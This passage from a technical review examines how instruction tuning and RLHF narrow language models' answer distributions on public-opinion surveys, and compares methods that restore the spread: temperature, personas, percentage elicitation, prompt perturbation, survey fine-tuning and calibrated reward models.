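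The two columns of model results also come from different methods, since only the tuned models wrote out percentages. When Hu and colleagues read token probabilities from tuned models instead, every model they checked scored much lower, and many scored far below zero. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports a similar gap for GPT-4o on 100 OpinionQA questions. The model's stated percentages were a distance of 0.22 from Pew's results, and pooled answers from simulated people were 0.46 away. If SIMBENCH had used token probabilities throughout, tuning would probably have stopped helping at a lower level of disagreement.

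Hu and colleagues attribute their result to the direction of the KL divergence that each kind of training minimises. Next-token training pushes a model to cover all the common answers. RLHF penalises the model for giving probability to replies that are unlikely under the target distribution, so the model can concentrate on one good reply and neglect others. The researchers regard the SIMBENCH pattern as strong support for this explanation.

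The support is weaker than they suggest. Both divergences are zero when the model matches its target, and a model choosing among four letters can match any target. The difference between the divergences matters when a model can't match its target, which may happen with long replies but is less likely with single-letter survey answers. A narrow target, such as a small β produces, is a simpler explanation. Any process that narrowed the answers, including supervised fine-tuning, would also bring them closer to the public's on questions with a consensus and move them further away on divided ones.

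### Separating entropy from the other effects of tuning

Besides making answers more confident, tuning may make a model better at understanding the request or at taking the role of the group in the prompt. Hu and colleagues separated these benefits from the harm of lower entropy with a mediation analysis, which combines two regressions. The first estimates the 0.11 fall in normalised entropy reported earlier. The second, with the same adjustments, estimates how the SIMBENCH score depends on that entropy and on tuning, each with the other held constant.

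| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Change in normalised entropy from tuning | −0.11 |
| Change in score per unit of normalised entropy | +15.60 |
| Effect of tuning through lower entropy | −1.74 points |
| All other effects of tuning | +6.46 points |
| Total effect of tuning | +4.72 points |

The effect through entropy is the product of the first two rows, apart from rounding. On these figures, tuned models predict people better on average despite their narrower answers, and would predict them even better if their answers stayed as varied as their base models' answers.

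Hu and colleagues think the 6.46 points probably come from better instruction-following. But they measured base models by token probabilities and tuned models by written percentages, so the estimate includes any effect of the better read-out. Their check suggests this effect is large.

The 1.74 points are an average over questions on which entropy has opposite effects. In the second regression, an extra unit of entropy adds 15.60 points whether people agree or not, but the earlier calculations show that it should subtract points when nearly everyone agrees and the model knows the popular answer. The loss would be smaller on a benchmark with more consensus questions, and there might even be a gain.

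Training on human choices produced a different pattern from ordinary tuning. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on data from psychology experiments, scored 8.54, compared with 1.21 for the base model and 16.56 for Meta's tuned version. Centaur and the base model did best on questions that divided people, while Meta's version did best on questions where people agreed. At 8 billion parameters, the model trained on experiment data scored 14.50 and Meta's tuned version scored −0.15.

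A model's answers can vary as much as the public's and still be far from them if the model favours the wrong answer. On a test of Machiavellianism, a survey of conspiracy beliefs and the joke ratings, even the best models did very poorly, often worse than an even split across the possible answers. Hu and colleagues suggest that safety training makes it harder for models to simulate views that conflict with the training's aims.

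### Scrambling the answers

A base model's answers might be close to the public's because it gives more probability to the answers people prefer, or only because its probabilities are spread out. Sorensen and colleagues tested this by randomly reassigning each model's probabilities among the answers to a question. If a model gives three answers 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the scrambled version might give them 10, 60 and 30. The entropy stays the same, but which answer gets which probability is now random, so any remaining closeness to the public comes from the spread alone.

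The table shows Jensen–Shannon distances from American answers to GlobalOpinionQA, before and after scrambling.

| Base and tuned model | Base, intact | Tuned, intact | Base, scrambled | Tuned, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, Alpaca | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| LLaMA, Tulu | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B, Chat | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 13B, Chat | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
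| Gemma 7B, IT | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| davinci-002, gpt-3.5-turbo | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

In four of the six comparisons, the base model's distribution is closer to Americans' answers, even after being randomly scrambled, than the tuned model's intact distribution. The exceptions are Alpaca, which lost the least entropy of the tuned models on these questions, and gpt-3.5-turbo, whose base model is uncertain.

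In all six comparisons, the base model's lead is at least as large after the answers are scrambled as before. Llama 2 7B, for example, is 0.13 closer to the public than its chat version with intact answers, and 0.15 closer when both models' answers are scrambled. If base models led because they knew more about American opinion, scrambling should have reduced their lead.

Base models' answers may still reflect something about public opinion, because scrambling the answer labels moved them 0.07 to 0.14 further from the public's. It moved the tuned models' answers 0.09 to 0.17 further away, and in every pair the increase was at least as large for the tuned model as for its base model. This doesn't show that tuned models' answers reflect opinion better, because scrambling changes a narrow distribution more than a broad one and leaves an even split unchanged. Some of the increase may also be unrelated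 to opinion. For example, if people and models both tend not to choose the last option, scrambling removes that similarity too.

The personality items provide less evidence that the models know how people answer. Scrambling left the Llama 2 13B base model's distance from the human answers at 0.42 and reduced davinci-002's from 0.60 to 0.55. Sorensen and colleagues conclude only that entropy accounts for some of the similarity and that the choice of answers may also account for some. Their figures support a stronger conclusion for American opinion, that spread explains essentially all of the difference between base and tuned models. Relatedly, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models matched a population group better the closer the group's answers were to an even split.

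### Whether narrow answers are a fault

In a simulated survey, answers that vary little on questions that divide the public are an error. Researchers disagree about whether such answers are also a fault in an assistant.

Sorensen and colleagues argue that AI systems should reflect the diversity of human values, and that training on an average preference treats disagreement as noise. They also cite evidence that outcomes become less fair when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Santurkar and colleagues point out that subjective questions have no correct response, and that any reply, even a refusal, expresses an opinion that can affect the user. A chatbot that gives all its users the same opinion could therefore have a large combined influence.

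But matching a population has problems, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. Developers must choose the population, and the right choice is unclear for a general product such as ChatGPT. A model that matched it would express harmful views as often as people in it hold them. Random variation is also unwelcome where behaviour needs tight control, as in customer support. Sorensen and colleagues recommend matching a population only for some uses.

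*Express Your Doubts* (2025) makes a more basic objection to matching the public's answers. If 10 per cent of people believed that the Earth was flat, a model that matched them would assert it in about one conversation in ten. The objection also applies when every view is legitimate, because a user who sees one reply would not learn from it that others disagree. The alternative is a single reply that describes the range of opinion. This is a strong argument about what one user should read, but it does not remove the concern about the combined influence of replies on many users, since varied one-sided replies would at least not push everyone in the same direction.

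A reply that covers several views could meet both concerns, and some tuned models already tend to write such replies. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett found that the Llama 2 chat model did so more often than its base model, while its replies varied less. They used 434 questions about controversial topics, such as whether the pay gap is a myth, and had GPT-4 label each of a model's five replies to a question as "yes", "no", "both" or "other".

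Five replies of "both" have an entropy of zero, while three of "yes" and two of "no" have an entropy of 0.67 nats. But someone who read one reply from each model would usually learn more about the disagreement from the chat model. Its replies were also longer, averaging 412 words compared with 37.

Lake and colleagues also checked whether the chat model had dropped anything useful, using 50 open-ended questions, such as how to improve time management. When a base reply contained information that the chat reply lacked, GPT-4 usually rated the base reply as unhelpful. They conclude that much of the apparent loss of diversity comes from removing poor content and combining the rest. The base model's replies shifted in the same direction without further training when its prompt included examples of an assistant's replies.

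These results cover small models, rely heavily on GPT-4's judgements and exclude survey-style questions about identity, which Lake and colleagues treat as a separate matter. They also describe how tuning changed Llama 2 without establishing what tuning should do. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless cites them as showing that alignment should move towards covering several views in one reply, and trains models to do so. A drawback is that a model that always presents two sides can make a fringe view look as well supported as a common one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has.

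*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that high entropy does not guarantee coverage of the views people hold, because it can also come from uncertainty that does not reflect human disagreement. Low entropy on a survey is equally ambiguous. If a question offers "it depends" as option C, a model that would explain both sides in conversation may put 99 per cent on C, while a model that consistently favours one side may put 99 per cent on A. The two models have the same entropy, and both may be far from the public's answers, but only the second would give users a one-sided answer.

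## Prompts, sampling methods and fine-tuning that restore the spread

A tuned model that gives one answer 99 per cent of the time may have lost what its base model learned about the other answers, or it may still have that information but not show it in single answers. Attempts to restore the spread help distinguish these possibilities. If a new prompt or sampling method brings a model's answers closer to the public's without giving it any survey data, the model probably had the information already. A gain from further training is harder to interpret, because the training data may have supplied the missing information.

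As the earlier comparisons with an even split showed, a gain can also come from spread alone, without any information about people.

### Raising the temperature

Sampling at temperature T divides every log-probability by T. If the log-probabilities of two answers differ by g nats, the odds between them become e^(g/T). A 70/30 split needs odds of 7 to 3, so

T = g / ln(7/3) = g / 0.847.

For a gap of 14 nats, this gives the temperature of about 17 mentioned earlier. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee measured a gap of 14.75 nats when they asked GPT-4o for exactly this split. The gap was 6.5 nats without the request, so asking for a mixture made the model put more probability on one answer.

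The table gives the probability of the less likely answer, for a gap of 14 nats and for a moderate gap of 2.

| Temperature | Gap of 14 nats | Gap of 2 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00008% | 12% |
| 2 | 0.09% | 27% |
| 5 | 5.7% | 40% |
| 17 | 30% | 47% |

No single temperature suits both gaps. A temperature of 17 produces the requested split for the first gap but an almost even split for the second. High temperatures also make the model more likely to produce text that isn't an answer. Suppose 100,000 other tokens are each 20 nats less likely than the top answer. At a temperature of 1, their combined probability is about 0.02 per cent. At 17, they are together more than 20,000 times as likely as the two answers in the first column combined, unless the researcher restricts the choice to valid answers.

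Raising the temperature within the range that OpenAI's interface allows brought survey answers only slightly closer to those of real respondents. When GPT-4o answered 13 OpinionQA questions as 100 described people, increasing the temperature from 1 to 1.5 reduced the average total variation distance to Pew's results from 0.479 to 0.463.

In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo could set any temperature for the answer probabilities of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small tuned model. The model's average Wasserstein distance from the human answers in OpinionQA was 0.22. A single temperature fitted to the training questions reduced this to 0.17, and using the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11. But finding the best temperature for a question requires the human answers the researcher is trying to predict.

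Even the best temperature leaves the answers in the same order of probability, so it can't correct a model that favours the wrong answer. Both of Jo's gains may also come partly from flattening the distribution, so they are weak evidence that the model's probabilities still contained information about the public.

Extra randomness can also make simulated people less realistic. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* examined correlations between simulated people's scores on different psychological questionnaires. For all three models tested, raising the temperature above the model's default increased the average error in these correlations. For Qwen3.8 27B, a 0.4 increase in temperature raised the error from 0.228 to 0.314.

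### Describing different people

Persona prompting means asking a model to answer as each of many described people, then pooling the answers. By the averaging identity, the pooled entropy combines the spread within each persona with the differences between personas, so the pooled answers can vary even if each persona's answer never changes.

GPT-4o comes close to this extreme. Jang and colleagues described each persona by race, sex, age, education, income and party, using combinations found among Pew's respondents. GPT-4o gave the same answer in every call for 57 of 100 persona–question pairs, and gave one answer in more than 90 per cent of the calls for another 23. So most of any variety in the pooled answers has to come from differences between personas.

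A model that gives one answer per description leaves out the disagreement among people who share the same six attributes. Repeating an answer isn't an error in itself, since a real person would also be consistent.

The invented example below shows the effect on two yes-or-no questions. The public consists of two groups of equal size, and the model always gives the majority answer of the group described in the prompt.

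| | "Yes" in group 1 | "Yes" in group 2 | "Yes" overall | Average entropy within groups | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, people | 70% | 30% | 50% | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Question 1, model | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0.69 |
| Question 2, people | 70% | 60% | 65% | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Question 2, model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

On the first question, the model's overall result is exactly right, but its answers make the two groups look completely opposed. On the second, both groups have the same majority, so the 35 per cent who said "no" are missing from its results.

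GPT-4o's pooled answers came no closer to Pew's results when Jang and colleagues based the personas on the people who had answered each question. The distance was 0.48, compared with the 0.46 reported earlier, and the difference was small enough to be chance.

Longer descriptions can produce much more variety. In the open-weight study, the researchers put a real person's answers to the Big Five Inventory, a 44-item personality questionnaire, into each prompt. Across prompts based on different people, the mean entropy of Llama 3.1 70B's answers to the Maximization Scale rose from 1.24 to 2.01 bits, which closed about 80 per cent of the gap with human respondents. The published figures are for pooled answers, so they do not show how much of the increase came from variation within each simulated person.

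The added variety on the Maximization Scale was almost unrelated to the real people's scores. The correlation between simulated and real scores averaged −0.02 across eight different questionnaires used as context, and was 0.03 when the prompt contained the person's answers to 14 questionnaires. With 14 questionnaires, the average correlation across the study's 19 traits was 0.42, and the Maximization Scale had the lowest.

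The persona prompts show that Llama 3.1 could still give the less common answers after tuning, but not that it could predict which people would give them.

### Asking for percentages

Jang and colleagues prompted GPT-4o once per question, with no persona, and asked what share of the population would choose each option. The resulting percentages were only 0.22 from Pew's results.

This advantage over pooled personas is the knowledge-to-simulation gap that Meister and colleagues reported earlier in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling, which prompts a model to write out possible answers with their probabilities. On the same 100 questions, this method came within 0.23 of Pew's results, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 0.22.

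Jang and colleagues used artificial tasks to find out why describing a distribution works better. They tried eight prompts that asked GPT-4o for one answer at a time. Some told the model about its past bias or showed it 20 example answers, and others asked it to reason in steps. The answers' average distance from the requested distributions was at least 0.43 with every prompt, but only 0.03 when one call asked for a list of 20 answers or for the probabilities themselves.

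One of the failed prompts gave the model a procedure that would work if it could choose random numbers. For a 70/30 split, the model had to think of a number between 0 and 1 and answer A if the number was below 0.7. Its numbers all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A.

List length also affected the distance. For an even split over the numbers 1 to 5, the distance was 0.60 when GPT-4o wrote lists of one number, 0.24 for two and zero for five. In a longer list, the model can use its earlier answers to balance later ones. The 20-item lists were also in nearly the same order in every call, which independent random draws would not produce.

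The artificial tasks show that a tuned model can write out the right distribution when the prompt states it, but not that it has any information about public opinion. The OpinionQA result is more informative because the prompt did not contain Pew's figures. Some of that gain could still come from spreading the percentages more evenly, since an even split would also be closer than 0.46 to many human distributions. On SIMBENCH, however, the larger tuned models' written percentages predicted people's answers better than an even split did. Together, these results are good evidence that those models keep substantial information about public opinion that their single answers do not show. Testing whether tuning erased any such information would require asking the base models for the same estimates.

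Even on the 25 questions where GPT-4o's percentages were least accurate, they were closer to Pew's results than the pooled personas were, at 0.34 compared with 0.49. The advantage also held for three open tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which scored between 0.24 and 0.29 with percentages and between 0.44 and 0.53 with personas, although two of them did not return usable percentages for every question.

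Percentages are therefore a sensible way to estimate how a population would answer one question. They do not provide the simulated individuals a researcher needs to study how people interact or how one person's answers relate to each other.

### Changing the order and wording between calls

For studies that need individual answers, Jang and colleagues suggest varying the form of the question from one persona to the next. Their method, Prompt-Perturbed Argyle, is named after Lisa Argyle, whose team introduced this use of personas. For each call, it randomly picks one of four option orders, one of three wordings and one of three positions for the persona description. The method reduced the distance between GPT-4o's answers and Pew's results from 0.46 to 0.36 without extra calls.

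On the 13 questions used for the temperature test, changing only the option order produced 60 per cent of the improvement, and changing only the wording produced 56 per cent. Changing both produced 99 per cent, so the position of the description hardly mattered. Random changes to spaces, punctuation and the words before the question produced 13 per cent.

Varying the prompt raised the entropy of a persona's answers to the same question from 0.145 to 0.562 nats. At least part of this increase may be mutual information between the answer and the form of the question, so the added variety may be just noise.

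On 20 questions, varying the prompt reduced the distance by 0.27 per nat of added entropy, and raising the temperature reduced it by 0.21. These similar rates do not rule out noise as the explanation for the improvement, since one would expect them if most of the benefit came from more spread, whatever its source. Jang and colleagues accept that almost any added spread helps a collapsed model, and they report three tests for structure in the new answers.

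The first test compares personas who lean Democratic with those who lean Republican. The number of questions with a statistically significant difference between the two groups rose from 27 to 33 out of 50, and the number on which all personas gave the same answer fell from 6 to 2. Noise that affected both groups equally would have blurred the differences between them.

The second test compares the party gaps with Pew's. The correlation between them rose from 0.573 to 0.678, and the number of questions with a gap in the right direction rose from 16 to 19 out of only 25 (64 to 76 per cent). Both tests suggest that the changes are not pure noise, but the improvements are modest.

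The third test is whether the pooled answers move closer to the percentages that the same model writes. For Qwen3 8B, the distance from those percentages fell from 0.507 to 0.291. The new answers were further from an even split, at a distance of 0.360, than from the written percentages. The tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B showed the same pattern.

Adding noise could be enough to pass this third test. Suppose a model writes percentages of 10, 40, 30, 15 and 5 for five options, but its personas all choose the second. The distance between the personas' answers and the written percentages is 0.60. Replacing half the answers with random choices would change the shares to 10, 60, 10, 10 and 10 per cent. This would reduce the distance to 0.25 and leave the answers 0.40 from an even split, without using any information about opinions.

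These results fit the finding by Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner that averaging over option orders pushes answers towards an even split. A divided public's answers lie somewhere between a single answer and an even split, so moving a collapsed model towards an even split can also bring it closer to the public. Even with varied prompts, GPT-4o remained far from an even split, with each persona's entropy only about a third of the maximum.

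Varying the prompt can move a model's answers too far when they start closer to the public's. On eight questions with two options, it increased the distance between the tuned Qwen2.5 7B's answers and the public's from 0.150 to 0.222. It reduced the distance on questions with three or four options, where the starting distances were over 0.36.

The method also depends on a weakness of the model, which can change its answer when the same options are reordered. Jang and colleagues do not know why a new order changes GPT-4o's preferred answer. They suggest that varying the prompt partly releases information that tuning suppressed, and the party results give this some support. The results from asking for percentages are stronger evidence that the information survives, because they don't rely on answers that change with the layout of the question.

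### Training on survey distributions

Another approach is to train the model on the results of real surveys. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues built SubPOP, a dataset with 3,229 training questions from Pew surveys that are not part of OpinionQA. For each question, the training data show how answers were distributed within each of 22 groups, such as Democrats, Hindus or people in the South.

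The prompt names a group and asks the survey question. Training then adjusts the model's probabilities for the answer letters to reduce the KL divergence defined earlier, where p is the share of the group that chose each answer and q is the model's probability for it. This is supervised training, like ordinary SFT, but the target is the whole distribution of answers instead of one reply.

The choice of training target made a large difference. Suh and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on the full distributions and, separately, on only the most popular answer to each question. The average Wasserstein distance on OpinionQA fell from 0.173 before training to 0.106 with the full distributions and 0.163 with the most popular answers.

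They also trained the chat version, which Meta had tuned with RLHF. The table shows the average distances on OpinionQA and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, run by a different organisation. The last row shows how far apart two sets of human answers would be by chance, because different people took part.

| | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.178 | 0.208 |
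| Llama 2 7B base, before training | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama 2 7B base, after training | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, before training | 0.308 | 0.383 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, after training | 0.109 | 0.148 |
| Resampled human respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Before fine-tuning, the chat model put a high probability on a single letter, such as "A", and its answer distribution was much further from people's than an even split across the options was. Fine-tuning almost closed its gap with the base model on OpinionQA. Flattening the distribution can't alone explain this improvement, because both fine-tuned models were much closer to people's answers than an even split was. On the General Social Survey, the chat model still did worse than the base model.

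The chat model could therefore still be trained to give varied and fairly accurate answers after RLHF. But the experiment can't show whether the model recovered information it already had or learned it from SubPOP. Before this training, the base model did hardly better than an even split, so it hadn't shown much knowledge of these groups either. The chat model's remaining disadvantage on the second survey might mean that RLHF erased something useful, or only that it made the model's answer patterns harder to change.

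Fine-tuning also helped with groups missing from the training data. SubPOP's training set has no age groups, yet training the base version of Llama 2 7B on it closed 38 to 55 per cent of the gap between the model's original distance and the human limit for the four age groups tested. A quarter of the training data gave the base models 72 to 78 per cent of the full improvement. This may be because the models already contained some information about the groups, and training mainly taught them to use it in their answers. But diminishing returns are common in fine-tuning, so the early gains don't prove this.

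In Jo's experiments, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct trained on OpinionQA had an average distance of 0.13 on questions it had not seen and 0.12 on its training questions. The result on the unseen questions is close to the 0.11 obtained by using the answers to choose the best temperature, and it doesn't require the answers to those questions.

Jo then trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on the others. Training on nearly any topic improved the match on the rest. Part of this gain could come from the model learning to spread probability more widely. The gains were largest between related topics, such as from politics or COVID-19 to trust in institutions, which suggests that the model also learned or recovered something about people's opinions.

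After training on OpinionQA, the model's answers to a general knowledge test became less certain and less accurate on nearly all of the 15 subjects Jo plotted. Jo suggests that training on answer letters disrupted how the model used letters in other settings. Its replies to ordinary requests did not noticeably change.

Training on short written answers had different side effects. Jo used survey questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as "Besides books, name something people read." The model's score on the knowledge test improved and its jokes became more varied, but it began to leave out punchlines and cut off about a third of its short stories. A method can therefore restore variety in one kind of answer while damaging the quality of another.

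### Rewards that preserve disagreement

Developers could also try to preserve the spread during preference tuning. Ordinary RLHF, with its single reward model, can turn a 60/40 preference into a 98/2 split, as shown earlier. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose training several weighted reward models. For every pair of replies, the total weight of the models that score a reply higher should match the share of raters who prefer it. They call this property pairwise calibration.

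In the 60/40 example, one reward model with a weight of 0.6 could score A higher, and another with a weight of 0.4 could score B higher. The developer would tune a separate language model with each reward model, then choose between the language models at random according to the weights. Even if each language model always gave the answer its reward model scored higher, answers across users would split 60/40. As with personas, the disagreement would be between the models rather than within each one.

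Halpern and colleagues prove that a number of reward models proportional to 1/ε is enough to keep the average squared error below ε, however many raters there are. Finding a perfect set is computationally hard even in a simple case, so they add reward models one at a time and train each on the error that remains. The resulting sets matched the raters' judgements better than the best possible single reward.

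Matching raters' preferences between pairs of answers still does not guarantee the right distribution on a survey question with more than two answers. Suppose half of the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair is tied, and the first choices are 50 per cent A, 0 per cent B and 50 per cent C. If the raters were instead spread evenly over all six rankings, every pair would again be tied, but each answer would be the first choice of a third of the raters. Reward models that fit the pairs perfectly could therefore produce a 50/0/50 split for a public that divides into thirds.

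The method also needs data that record how many raters preferred each reply. Preference data like OLMo 2's, where one judge picks a winner, lack these counts. Jang and colleagues suggest a different training change, rewarding groups of answers for matching a distribution instead of rewarding each answer separately, but they have not tested it.
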